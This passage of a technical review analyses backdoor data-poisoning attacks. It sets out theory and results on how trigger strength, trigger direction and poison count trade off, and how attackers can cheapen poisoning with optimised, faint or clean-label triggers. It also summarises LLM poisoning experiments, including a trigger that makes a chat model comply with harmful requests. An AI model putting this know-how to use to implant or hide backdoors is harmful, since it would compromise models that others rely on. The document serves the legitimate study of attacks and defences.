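The model has two classes, a source class and a target class. Each example is a list of numbers, like the pixel values of an image. The examples of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Both clouds have the same shape, but one is centred at μ and the other at −μ.

The attacker takes a fraction π of the source-class examples, adds the trigger αv to each one and changes its label to the target class. Here v is a unit vector and α is the trigger strength. The training data then form three clusters.

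| Cluster | Centre | Label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | μ | source | (1 − π)/2 |
| Clean target | −μ | target | 1/2 |
| Poisoned | μ + αv | target | π/2 |

If the source class is frogs and the target class is birds, the third cluster consists of frogs with a trigger and the label "bird".

S is the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the scatter. A classifier trained on clean data is right with probability Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For S = 1.5, this is 93.3%. T converts the trigger's strength, α, into the same units, so the trigger moves an example by αT standard deviations. Seddik and Seddik assume that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, because otherwise even an unpoisoned classifier would respond to the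 trigger.

### Why a linear learner depends on πα²

The linear learner outputs a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and training chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error. The coordinate along the trigger direction is enough to show what the poison does, here with T = 1.

A weight on this coordinate helps the learner to fit the poisoned examples. Their share of the data is proportional to π and they lie a distance α from the rest, so the benefit is proportional to πα. The weight also has a cost. Clean examples vary along the trigger direction too, and a weight on that direction turns their variation into error. Poisoned examples add more variation the farther out they lie. For small π, the weight that balances these effects is proportional to

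πα / (2 + πα²).

At test time the attacker adds the same trigger, which moves an image by α along this coordinate. The score therefore changes by α times the weight, an amount proportional to

πα² / (2 + πα²).

Only the product πα² matters. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poisoned examples has to make the trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect, so the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). Seddik and Seddik's full expression for the attack success rate, in the limit of very few poisoned examples, is

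ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)), with e = πα²T².

### Why a feature learner depends on πα⁴

The second learner has one extra part. It measures the input along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by a number β:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

Training on clean data makes β zero, because the squared term doesn't help separate the two classes. It does help with poisoned data if u points along the trigger, because the poisoned examples then have a squared coordinate of about α², far above that of clean examples when the trigger is strong. This benefit is proportional to πα², and so is the size of β. A triggered test image also has a squared coordinate of about α², so the squared term changes its score by an amount proportional to πα² · α² = πα⁴.

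The neuron has in effect become a trigger detector, and its response rises much faster with trigger strength than a linear weight does. The formula for the success rate is the same as before, except that ϱ/(ϱ + 4) replaces e/(e + 2), where ϱ = πα⁴T⁴. As π shrinks, the required strength now grows only as π^(−1/4).

Neither learner loses much clean accuracy, because the change is proportional to π², which is tiny when the poison fraction is small. Both learners have the same maximum success rate, Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% for S = 1.5. The maximum is below 100% because, however strong the trigger, a few triggered images lie so deep in the source class that the classifier still labels them correctly.

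### Worked budget curves

Suppose the attacker wants a 90% success rate with S = 1.5 and T = 1. The formulas use

κ = S(S + z)/(1 + 2S²),

where z is the point with 90% of the bell curve below it, 1.28. This gives κ = 0.759 and κ/(1 − κ) = 3.14. The required strengths are then

linear learner: α = √(2 × 3.14/π)

feature learner: α = (4 × 3.14/π)^(1/4).

In these formulas π is the poison fraction, and 3.14 is close to the circle constant only by coincidence. At a poison fraction of 0.01, the linear learner needs a trigger strength of √628 = 25.1 and the feature learner needs 1,257^(1/4) = 5.95. The last column of the table gives the strengths from Seddik and Seddik's exact expressions for the feature learner, which don't assume that π is close to zero.

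| Poison fraction π | Linear learner | Feature learner | Feature learner, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 5.95 | 7.7 |
| 0.001 | 79.3 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

Reducing the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 means the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear learner and 3.2 times as strong for the feature learner. Someone using the linear formula would therefore greatly overestimate how conspicuous a trigger must be when few examples are poisoned.

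An attacker who weakens a trigger to make it harder to perceive has to poison more examples to compensate. Halving the strength takes four times as many poisoned examples with the linear learner, because πα² has to stay the same, and sixteen times as many with the feature learner. Every attack in the table needs fewer poisoned examples with the feature learner, which makes it easy to attack with a fairly strong trigger, but this advantage soon disappears as the trigger gets weaker.

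In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, halving the opacity of the noise overlay in both training and testing required more than ten times as many poisoned images, a factor closer to sixteen than to four. But they balanced the classes during training, which may make that factor misleading, so we can't use these results to choose between the two formulas.

### How far the formulas hold

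The simple formula for the feature learner describes the limit in which the poison fraction approaches zero and the trigger strength grows without bound. At a poison fraction of 0.01, it overestimates the attacker's success. At a strength of 5.95, the exact expressions give a success rate of about 80%, not the predicted 90%. This is partly because the squared term also amplifies the random scatter of triggered images, so some fall on the wrong side of the boundary. When the poison fraction falls a hundredfold, the exact strengths in the table rise by a factor of 2.5, not the predicted 3.2. The linear formula is already accurate at a poison fraction of 0.01.

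Seddik and Seddik also model the feature learner as a single neuron, and they set its direction u by hand to match the trigger. To check this assumption, they trained the direction as well, with π = 0.1 and S = 1.5. The learned direction's overlap with the trigger fell from 95% of the maximum possible at a strength of 4 to 64% at a strength of 16, but the success rate stayed within three percentage points of the best that any direction could give.

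In contrast, a direction frozen at a random starting point barely responds to the trigger. For inputs with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, its typical overlap with the trigger is about 2% of the maximum. The squared term becomes the easier route for the attacker only when the overlap exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum, where π is the poison fraction. This threshold is 32% at a poison fraction of 0.01 and 10% at 0.0001. A network with frozen layers should therefore usually be harder to backdoor, unless one of its fixed features matches the trigger. That would fit Chen and colleagues' mixed results on the mostly frozen VGG-Face.

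Seddik and Seddik measured budget curves on synthetic data and on data modeled on pairs of classes from three image datasets: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated each image class's average and covariance, drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussian distributions with those statistics, poisoned those points, and trained the neuron on them instead of on the images. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear learner and −1/4 for the feature learner. The experiments confirm the algebra with realistic covariances, but they don't test whether real images behave like Gaussian data.

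The bottom row of the table of required strengths also assumes a poison fraction 100 times smaller than the smallest one tested. That fraction, 0.0001, amounts to half an image in a class of 5,000.

On the synthetic data, the two laws give opposite predictions for whether 5% poison at strength 3 works better than 1% poison at strength 5. The first setting has the larger πα² (0.45 against 0.25), so it should do better on a linear learner, and its measured success rate was indeed higher (43% against 33%). The second has the larger πα⁴ (6.25 against 4.05), so it should do better on a feature learner, and it did so by a small margin (70% against 67%).

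The theory matches the order of the measured success rates better than their values. With S = 1.5 and T = 1, the linear formula gives a success rate of about 14% for 1% poison at strength 5, less than half the measured 33%. In the same results, clean accuracy on MNIST is 97% for the feature learner but 85% for the linear one, although the theory gives both the same clean accuracy. The theory must therefore leave out some difference between the two learners, which may explain part of the gap in their success rates.

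Seddik and Seddik also compared a neural network trained with nearly fixed features to the same network trained with features that adapt. The network with adapting features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. This supports the claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to implant in models larger than a single neuron, but it is weaker evidence that the exponent of −1/4 holds in deep networks.

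### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

In Seddik and Seddik's model, a stronger trigger makes the attack more successful, up to a maximum. Flynn and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from a very similar model, which also uses two Gaussian clouds and adds a trigger to relabelled examples of one class. But they hold the test trigger at a fixed strength and vary only the training trigger, as when an attacker can put only a small sticker on a real stop sign but can edit the training photographs freely.

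Flynn and colleagues study linear classifiers with several kinds of loss, and call the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction the trigger alignment. For squared error, it has the form

alignment = Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive numbers that don't depend on α. The alignment rises roughly in proportion to α at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls roughly as 1/α. A very strong trigger needs only a small weight, and a larger one would even increase the squared error by overshooting the label. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak at a finite strength also exists for logistic regression, where the loss on such easy examples almost vanishes and they stop influencing the weights.

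If the data scatter equally in all directions and the penalty on large weights is negligible, the peak lies at

α*² = (1 + m²) / (φ(1 + (1 − φ)m²)),

where m is the length of μ and φ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset. For m = 1.5 and φ = 5%, this gives 3.25/(0.05 × 3.14) = 20.7, so the peak is at α* = 4.55. With φ = 1% it moves out to about 10. An attacker with fewer poisoned examples should therefore use a stronger training trigger even when the test trigger stays the same.

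The two theories are compatible because Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in training and testing. In Flynn and colleagues' formula, a trigger's effect on a test image is the alignment multiplied by the test strength. The next table uses the worked example with 5% of the dataset poisoned.

| Training strength | Effect of a fixed test trigger, as a share of its peak | Effect of a test trigger as strong as the training trigger, as a share of its upper limit |
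|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 5% |
| 2 | 74% | 16% |
| 4.55 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 95% |

Beyond the peak, the classifier puts less weight on the trigger direction, but if the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, its added strength more than offsets the lower weight. Seddik and Seddik's linear weight, πα/(2 + πα²), has the same shape. At π = 0.1, which is 5% of the whole dataset, it peaks at √20 = 4.47, almost exactly the same place as in Flynn and colleagues' formula. The feature learner's β also eventually falls, in proportion to 1/α², so a fixed test trigger should have a best training strength for that learner too.

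When the test trigger is held fixed, the linear effect well below the peak is proportional to πα, so halving the training strength doubles the number of poisoned examples needed instead of quadrupling it. Chen and colleagues likewise needed about twice as many images for a faint noise overlay when they tested with a strong one.

The success rate and the alignment peak at slightly different trigger strengths, because the success rate also depends on how much weight the classifier puts on the difference between the classes. This weight keeps rising as the training trigger gets stronger. For the same reason, Flynn and colleagues find that a stronger training trigger improves clean accuracy. Frogs labelled "bird" confuse the classifier when a weak trigger leaves them among ordinary frogs, and a strong trigger moves them away from those frogs.

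On CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues tried 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 during training and fixed the strength at 0.5 during testing. Strength is the total length of the change across the twelve values of their 2×2 colour patch, so 0.5 shifts each value by about 37 levels out of 255. They trained logistic regression on the real photographs and on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances, and the results for both followed the predicted curves closely. Their test is stronger than Seddik and Seddik's because they poisoned actual photographs. Their ResNet-18 results show the same rise and fall, but they have no proof for networks that adapt their features.

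The trade-off applies only below the peak of the curve. Beyond the peak, a stronger training trigger is both easier to see and less effective, so an attacker who cares about visibility has no reason to use one.

### The direction of the trigger

Two triggers of the same strength can need very different numbers of poisoned examples if they change the image in different ways. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for squared error, the most damaging trigger of a given strength points in the direction where the data vary least. A linear learner can put a large weight on that direction without adding much error on clean examples, because they vary little along it.

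Seddik and Seddik write the reverse, that a trigger along a high-variance direction is cheaper for the attacker. Their formulas contradict this. They define

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the data vary in every direction. Along one of the data's own main axes of variation, with standard deviation s, this gives T = 1/s. Since the required strength is proportional to 1/T, it is proportional to s. With 1% of the source class poisoned, the simple formula for the feature learner gives a strength of 3.0 for s = 0.5, 5.95 for s = 1 and 11.9 for s = 2. The formula therefore agrees with Flynn and colleagues' result, and the sentence about high-variance directions appears to be a slip.

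The slip also affects how to read Seddik and Seddik's experiments. They chose the direction of greatest variance for their trigger, to imitate an attacker who hides it in the data's natural variation. By their formula, a trigger of a given strength needs the most poisoned examples in this direction, so equally strong triggers in other directions should need fewer than their measured curves suggest.

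The definition of T also helps to explain why small patches are easy to learn. If a trigger changes a single pixel, 1/T is the typical error in predicting that pixel from all the others with the best linear formula, rather than the overall spread of its brightness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so this error is small, and a modest change to one pixel counts as a large shift. People notice a small square for much the same reason, because it doesn't match its surroundings.

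In photographs, the directions of least variance are mostly fine textures in which neighbouring pixels alternate between lighter and darker. A faint texture of this kind might be both hard to see and easy to learn, which would weaken the link between visibility and the number of poisoned examples. Flynn and colleagues tested 20 directions on a ResNet-18, from the least to the most variable, with the same trigger strength in training and testing. They found higher success rates for low-variance directions but didn't measure how visible the triggers were.

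In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, however, Truong and colleagues' overlay of low-variance directions was not among their most effective triggers. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, may be less able than a linear learner to single out an arbitrary low-variance direction. Random cropping during training would also shift a fine texture relative to the pixel grid and blur the signal.

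### When a very small trigger is enough

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, take a more general approach. They don't fix the learner or assume that the data are Gaussian, and instead derive upper and lower limits on a poisoned model's error. Each training example has a probability ρ of receiving the trigger and the target label, so ρ is a share of the whole dataset. For a simple choice of loss, the upper limit for triggered inputs is

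error ≤ r/ρ + C · h/ρ.

Here r is the model's ordinary error on data like its training data, C is a constant, and h is the share of clean examples that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class centre, measured along the trigger direction. A longer trigger makes h smaller because fewer clean examples lie that far out.

Both terms grow as ρ shrinks, but a stronger trigger can reduce only the second. For Gaussian data, a small increase in strength reduces it a lot, because examples far from the mean are extremely rare. With a standard deviation of 1 and C = 1, keeping the second term at 0.1 takes a trigger of length 13.2 when ρ is 1% and 17.7 when ρ is 0.01%. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger therefore needs to be only a third stronger, a far smaller increase than in either of Seddik and Seddik's formulas. However, the first term becomes a hundred times larger,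 and offsetting that requires a smaller r, which usually takes more training data. These conditions are sufficient for an attack, but because the bound is an upper limit, the real error may be much lower and an attacker may need less.

Wang and colleagues also ask how strong a trigger has to be if ρ stays fixed while the number of training examples, n, grows. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's error does. For Gaussian data, the best trigger direction is again the one with the least variance, and the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to √(ln n). Going from 50,000 to 5 million examples therefore lengthens the trigger by only about 19%.

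If the clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small, as long as it isn't zero, and still succeed given enough data. For example, if every clean point lies on a flat sheet of paper, poisoned points just above the sheet never mix with clean ones, and a sufficiently flexible learner can separate them however small the gap. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why invisible triggers work, since high-dimensional data such as images often occupy only a small part of the space.

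The result has practical limits. Photographs contain sensor noise, so they vary slightly in nearly every direction. Image files usually store brightness in whole levels, so saving an image can erase a change much smaller than one level. The proof also assumes a fixed poison rate and a dataset that keeps growing, so the number of poisoned examples keeps growing too. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the poison rate shrinks towards zero, which would show how few poisoned examples an invisible trigger needs.

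One of their experiments is close to the flat-sheet case. They put a small square patch in the lower right corner of 5% of the training images and varied the patch's pixel value. The table gives their results for a ResNet.

| Pixel value of the patch (0 to 255) | MNIST success rate | MNIST clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 51% | 82% |
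| 3 | 91% | 89% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 93% |

The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so the pixels there hardly vary. A corner patch just one brightness level above black is invisible, yet it worked 72% of the time. However, clean accuracy was only 82%, compared with 99% for the brightest patch, presumably because the network could not reliably tell the patch from plain black. Anyone who tested the model would notice the low accuracy.

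The CIFAR-10 columns are harder to interpret. The patch replaces the original pixels, so a pixel value of 1 produces an almost black square, which is a large, visible change in a bright photograph. The pixel value therefore doesn't measure trigger strength on CIFAR-10 the way it does on MNIST.

Wang and colleagues also compared the changes four attacks make to CIFAR-10 images with the natural variation in each dimension. WaNet and two adaptive attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than the BadNets patch did, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that these attacks are more effective. In Hou and colleagues' results, however, the patch succeeded with far fewer poisoned images than WaNet. The theory covers only triggers that add the same change to every input, which WaNet's warp doesn't do, so the warp's larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions may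 be a poor guide to how easily a network learns it.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In all these formulas, the poisoned share of the data determines how strong the trigger has to be. For a fixed trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed should therefore grow in proportion to the clean dataset. Experiments on large language models contradicted this prediction.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. They wanted to make a model produce gibberish whenever the string appeared in its input, and they measured success by perplexity,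 a score that rises as text becomes less predictable.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, and on none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. By Seddik and Seddik's formulas, that difference should require a trigger 2.2 times as strong for a feature learner and 4.7 times as strong for a linear one, but the attack used the same trigger string on every model.

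Seddik and Seddik nevertheless present their result as a theoretical counterpart to this finding. Feature learning does reduce how much a small poison share weakens the attack, but for a trigger of fixed strength, their formula implies that the attacker must poison a constant share of the training data, not a constant number of examples. Larger models might learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poison in a larger training set. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time.

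The flat-sheet case suggests a better explanation. A string that almost never occurs in ordinary text is like a direction in which clean data don't vary. Adding clean documents therefore doesn't train the model to ignore the string, and the attack's success depends on how often the model trains on the triggered response. If this is right, a phrase that also appears in ordinary text should need more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, because each clean use trains the model not to give that response. Souly and colleagues didn't test such a phrase.

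In the same study, Souly and colleagues also continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a trigger that switched its output from English to German, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a minimum number of separate updates that include poisoned data, as well as a minimum number of poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

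Souly and colleagues tested stealth in the sense of a low poison rate, not perceptual stealth. Their trigger was a conspicuous piece of text, followed in the main experiment by a long run of gibberish. They never made the trigger fainter or compared it with a more natural phrase, so their results don't measure how much harder a subtler trigger would be to learn. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, published a sample document that any reader would recognise as abnormal.

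The finding affects how to interpret poison rates. If a constant number of poisoned examples also suffices for images, a warp that needs 1,000 images in CIFAR-10 would need about 1,000 in a dataset a hundred times larger, and its poison rate would fall from 2% to 0.02%. There is little evidence for images. WaNet needed about 10,000 images in Hou and colleagues' ImageNet test, but that test also used larger photographs and 200 classes instead of ten. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger language models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish.

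## Whether attackers can avoid the trade-off

The claimed trade-off follows from five assumptions about the trigger, the network and the attacker.

1. A trigger that people hardly notice is also a weak signal to the network.
2. A network needs more examples, or more training, before it responds reliably to a weak signal.
3. The trigger is as faint in use as it was in the training data.
4. Apart from the trigger and perhaps the label, the poisoned images are ordinary ones picked at random.
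5. The attacker supplies data but doesn't control the training.

If all five assumptions hold, an attacker who wants a fainter trigger has to poison more images or rely on longer training. Researchers have built attacks that violate each of them.

Breaking an assumption can lower the budget curve, so that every trigger strength needs fewer poisoned images but a faint trigger still needs more than a strong one. The trade-off disappears only if the curve becomes flat, so that a faint trigger needs no more poisoned images than a strong one. To distinguish these outcomes, an experiment has to compare triggers at the same visibility and poison rate and then vary one of the two, which few studies do.

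### Triggers that networks detect and people miss

The theories of linear learners suggest that a network can learn one change to an image much more easily than another of the same size. An attacker can exploit this by running a computer search for a pattern that strongly affects a network but stays within a limit on visible change. The search needs a surrogate model, a network that stands in for the victim's.

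Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, compared optimised and random triggers under the same limits. Each trigger could change at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in CIFAR-10 images, and at most 1,600 of the 16,384 pixels in photographs of 20 people from VGGFace2. In both cases, it could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacks poisoned 1% of each dataset and changed the labels of the poisoned images.

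| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, VGG | VGGFace2, ResNet | VGGFace2, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Optimised pattern, positions not optimised | 88.5% | 66.4% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| Optimised pattern and positions | 97.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the random and fully optimised triggers were about equally faint as measured by structural similarity to the original images (0.995 and 0.993), a common metric, but only the optimised one worked. The first assumption is therefore false as a general rule.

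The random trigger was probably a little weaker, because random noise stays below its limit in most pixels. If the noise was uniform between −8 and 8, its typical size was 4.6 levels, compared with 8 for a trigger that reaches the limit everywhere. This factor of 1.7 can't explain the whole gap, since the random trigger matched the optimised one only when its limit was three or four times as high.

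Gao and colleagues also asked 20 people to pick the altered image from a set of five, and each person did this five times. The participants were right 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The trigger is therefore hard to see, but it may not be invisible, because 100 answers are too few to rule out a true rate of 30%.

The optimised trigger reduces the number of images an attacker must poison, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. It exceeded a 90% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the dataset poisoned, or 250 images, whereas the other two triggers needed three or four times that poison rate. But its success rate still rose with the poison rate, the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes, so an attacker who made the trigger fainter would at some point have to poison more images.

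Part of the attack's success may not come from poisoning. The attack searches for a pattern that makes an unpoisoned surrogate assign images to the target class, and the patterns it finds lie where objects of that class usually appear, such as along an airplane's fuselage and wings. The same pattern might mislead the victim's network even without a backdoor. Luo and colleagues' optimised triggers misled networks without a backdoor up to 46% of the time. Gao and colleagues list no success rate for an unpoisoned network, so their results don't show how much the victim's network learned from the 500 poisoned images.

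The attacker needs computation and access to data to achieve the lower curve. Gao and colleagues used the whole training set to optimise their trigger. Someone who contributes a few pictures to another person's dataset could not do this. Exact knowledge of the victim's network matters less, because the attack also worked when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures.

*Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower poison rates for the ShadowPrint attack. With 0.01% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (five images), ShadowPrint succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the poisoned images' labels were changed, and almost as often when the labels were correct. The optimised trigger from Feng, Pu and colleagues, a different team, also worked at 0.01%.

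In ordinary poisoning, the network has to learn from the poisoned images both to represent triggered images similarly and to associate that representation with the target class. ShadowPrint does the first part in advance by optimising the trigger on a surrogate model until triggered images have similar representations. If the victim's network also represents them similarly, it only has to learn the association with the target class, and a handful of poisoned images may be enough.

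ShadowPrint lays its pattern over the whole image. It needs only a very small budget, but its success depends heavily on the pattern's opacity. Across nine pairings of surrogate and victim models on CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 20% and 57% at 10% opacity and at least 99% at 20% opacity.

It is also unclear whether people would notice the trigger, because Feng, Chen and colleagues report neither a human test nor an image-quality score. At 20% opacity, an overlay can change a pixel by up to 51 levels, over six times the limit that Gao and colleagues set. In their comparison, a cartoon overlay at 20% opacity had a structural similarity of only 0.774, the lowest of the attacks they measured. However, optimised noise may look quite different from a cartoon.

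The ordinary attack closest to ShadowPrint is the blended cartoon that Xie and colleagues tested at 20% opacity. It needed 150 poisoned images to reach 91.9%, while ShadowPrint never used more than 25. Optimisation seems to let attackers poison far fewer images at roughly the same trigger strength. Comparing the two attacks at equal visibility would require people to judge how visible each overlay is.

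ShadowPrint needs less data than Gao and colleagues' attack. With a tenth of the training set available for optimisation, its success rate ranged from 93% to nearly 100%. Another version used CIFAR-100 instead of any of the victim's data, and reached 91.3% on one network and 85.9% on another. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs much like the victim's, so the result may not carry over to unusual images such as medical scans.

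### A faint trigger in training and a strong one in use

An attacker who worries that someone will inspect the training data can use a faint trigger there and a more visible one once the model is trained. Turner and colleagues used faint corner patterns to show that a backdoor can seem to fail when tested with the faint trigger but still work almost every time with the trigger at full contrast.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, studied this mismatch for seven kinds of attack. They trained networks at various trigger strengths and tested each one at many strengths. The table shows some of their results with 5% of the dataset poisoned. The numbers in brackets are the strengths in training and in use, in each trigger's own units.

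| Trigger | Strong in training and in use | Faint in training, strong in use |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch (opacity) | 99.7% (1.0, 1.0) | 96.5% (0.4, 1.0) |
| Blended pattern (opacity) | 99.9% (0.3, 0.3) | 99.0% (0.07, 0.3) |
| SIG stripes (amplitude) | 96.5% (20, 20) | 96.5% (10, 20) |
| WaNet warp (displacement) | 99.8% (2.0, 2.0) | 99.9% (0.6, 2.0) |

Reducing the training overlay's opacity to less than a quarter lowered the attack success rate by one percentage point, and halving the stripes did not lower it at all. The budget curve is nearly flat over this range, probably because a stronger test trigger pushes the network further in a direction it has already learned. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons involved in the backdoor became more active as the test trigger got stronger.

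Attacks become less successful when the training trigger is too faint. When Lin and colleagues reduced the warp in training from 0.6 to 0.4, the success rate of the full-strength warp at test time dropped to 72.8%. Patches with a training opacity of 0.4 worked 67.7% of the time at the same opacity and 96.5% at full opacity. With a training opacity of 0.3, a test patch of the same opacity worked only 11.8% of the time, about as often as guessing, and Lin and colleagues consider still fainter patches too weak to create a backdoor. All of these results come from 2,500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. With fewer, the training trigger would presumably have to be stronger for the network to learn a backdoor that a strong test trigger could activate.

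The attacker instead gives up stealth at the moment of use, when anyone who looks at the input can see the trigger. This matters a lot for a sticker on a road sign or strange glasses at a guarded entrance, but less for a photograph uploaded to an automatic filter, which perhaps nobody will ever look at. Attackers in the physical world may need a strong trigger anyway. When Lin and colleagues tried stickers and translucent plastic sheets in front of a camera, the attacks succeeded only if the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the digital one in the training data.

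Strengthening a trigger after training doesn't always help the attack. On face photographs, enlarging a patch beyond its training size could make the attack fail, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the small overlap between the enlarged patch and the original. The warp's success rate fluctuated as its strength increased, but rose overall.

An attacker can keep the trigger faint in the training images and make it visible only in the images given to the trained model. For someone who inspects training data, this is probably the most worrying way around the trade-off, because the attacker needs no surrogate model, no knowledge of the rest of the dataset and no control over training.

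Lin and colleagues also tried the opposite, which is to make a backdoor respond to faint triggers in use. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with patches of a single opacity and tested the networks at a range of opacities. Even the best of these attacks worked only 10.61% of the time at the test opacity where it did worst. They then gave half of the poisoned images a patch at 0.7 opacity and the other half a patch at 0.1, and the worst case rose to 92.77%. (Their abstract credits this figure to a mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but their detailed results give 66.98% for that mixture.)

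Patches at 0.1 opacity are too faint to create a backdoor by themselves, so the visible patches must have helped the network learn the faint ones. Perhaps the visible patches made it more sensitive to that part of the image, as Alex and colleagues suspect happened with their single-pixel trigger.

Mixing keeps the number of poisoned images the same but makes half of them easy to spot. In this experiment, 2,500 training images had a clearly visible patch. The method suits an attacker who expects scrutiny when using the backdoor but doesn't expect anyone to inspect the training data.

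### Correct labels on images that are hard to classify

Wrong labels give a faint trigger away, but correct labels make any trigger harder to learn. The reason lies in how training assigns credit. With the usual loss, the force with which an image pushes up the score of its labelled class is proportional to

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the network already gives that class. If the network is 99% sure that a photograph shows a bird, the force is 0.01. If it gives "bird" only 10%, the force is 0.9, which is 90 times as strong. The trigger shares in this force along with everything else in the picture. A trigger on an easy bird photograph therefore gets hardly any credit once the network has learned to recognise birds.

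Early in training, before the network recognises birds, the trigger still competes with features that are useful for far more images. With 75 triggered images in a class of 5,000, the trigger helps to classify 1.5% of the class, while wings and beaks help to classify most of it.

This explains why the corner pattern of Turner and colleagues had little effect when they added it to fewer than 300 otherwise unaltered, correctly labelled images. They then made the poisoned images harder to classify, either by using an image generator to move each one slightly towards another class or by making small changes that confuse a separately trained network. A person would still recognise a bird in the picture, but the victim's network can't easily classify it without the trigger.

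The second version was more effective. With 75 images, it exceeded 50% success on half of the classes. With the same trigger and 1,250 unaltered images, only one class had passed that rate, so for at least four classes, making the images harder reduced the number needed by a factor of more than 16.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 altered photographs of automobiles and found that it was no higher than on clean images. When they removed the trigger from the same photographs, the loss stayed high throughout training. The network had evidently learned to classify these images by the trigger rather than memorising them.

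In the other experiment, they added random noise to the poisoned images. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it fail. Heavy noise removes the object from the picture, so the network can fit the label with only a weak link to the trigger. When the attack is used, however, the trigger has to override a clear picture of a frog or automobile. The most useful poisoned images seem to be those with strong evidence for the wrong class, which the network can outweigh only by relying heavily on the trigger. This would also explain why the image generator's blurry pictures worked less well.

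The attacker makes a faint trigger learnable by visibly changing the rest of the image. Turner and colleagues allowed changes with a length of up to 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is 5.4 levels per value, or a PSNR of 33.5 dB. Their faintest corner pattern changes 27 values by 16 levels each, for a length of 83, so the changes to the rest of the image can be more than three times as large as the trigger itself.

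Larger alterations made the attack more successful but the labels less plausible, so the attacker still faces a trade-off between stealth and ease of learning. Turner and colleagues chose their limit by looking at the pictures and keeping those whose labels still seemed right. They didn't test whether other people would notice the changes. In most of their experiments, they also assumed that the attacker knows the victim's network and has similar data. When they made the images harder by blending them with pictures from a related dataset, the attack was generally weaker than with the image generator but stronger than with unaltered images.

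Hayase and Oh's specially designed poisoned images similarly reduce the number of poisoned images needed when the labels are wrong. Such comparisons use the same trigger at test time, but the training images differ in visibility because the designed ones contain changes that the ordinary ones lack.

An attacker can also combine several of these methods. Turner and colleagues trained networks on altered, correctly labelled images with the faintest pattern in all four corners, then used the full-contrast pattern in testing. This attack succeeded with 300 or more poisoned images, while their plain patch with changed labels needed only about 75. The faint trigger with plausible labels therefore needed up to four times as many images, as well as a surrogate model, small changes to each picture and a visible trigger in use. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images improved the four-corner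 attack. Turner and colleagues suspect that this variety makes the objects harder to learn and so encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

### Choosing which images to poison

A less conspicuous method is to choose carefully which images to poison and change nothing in them except to add the trigger. The trigger is then as visible as before, apart from differences in how well each picture hides it, so needing fewer poisoned images is a real gain at equal trigger strength. Xia and colleagues reduced the number needed by searching for images that the network tends to forget.

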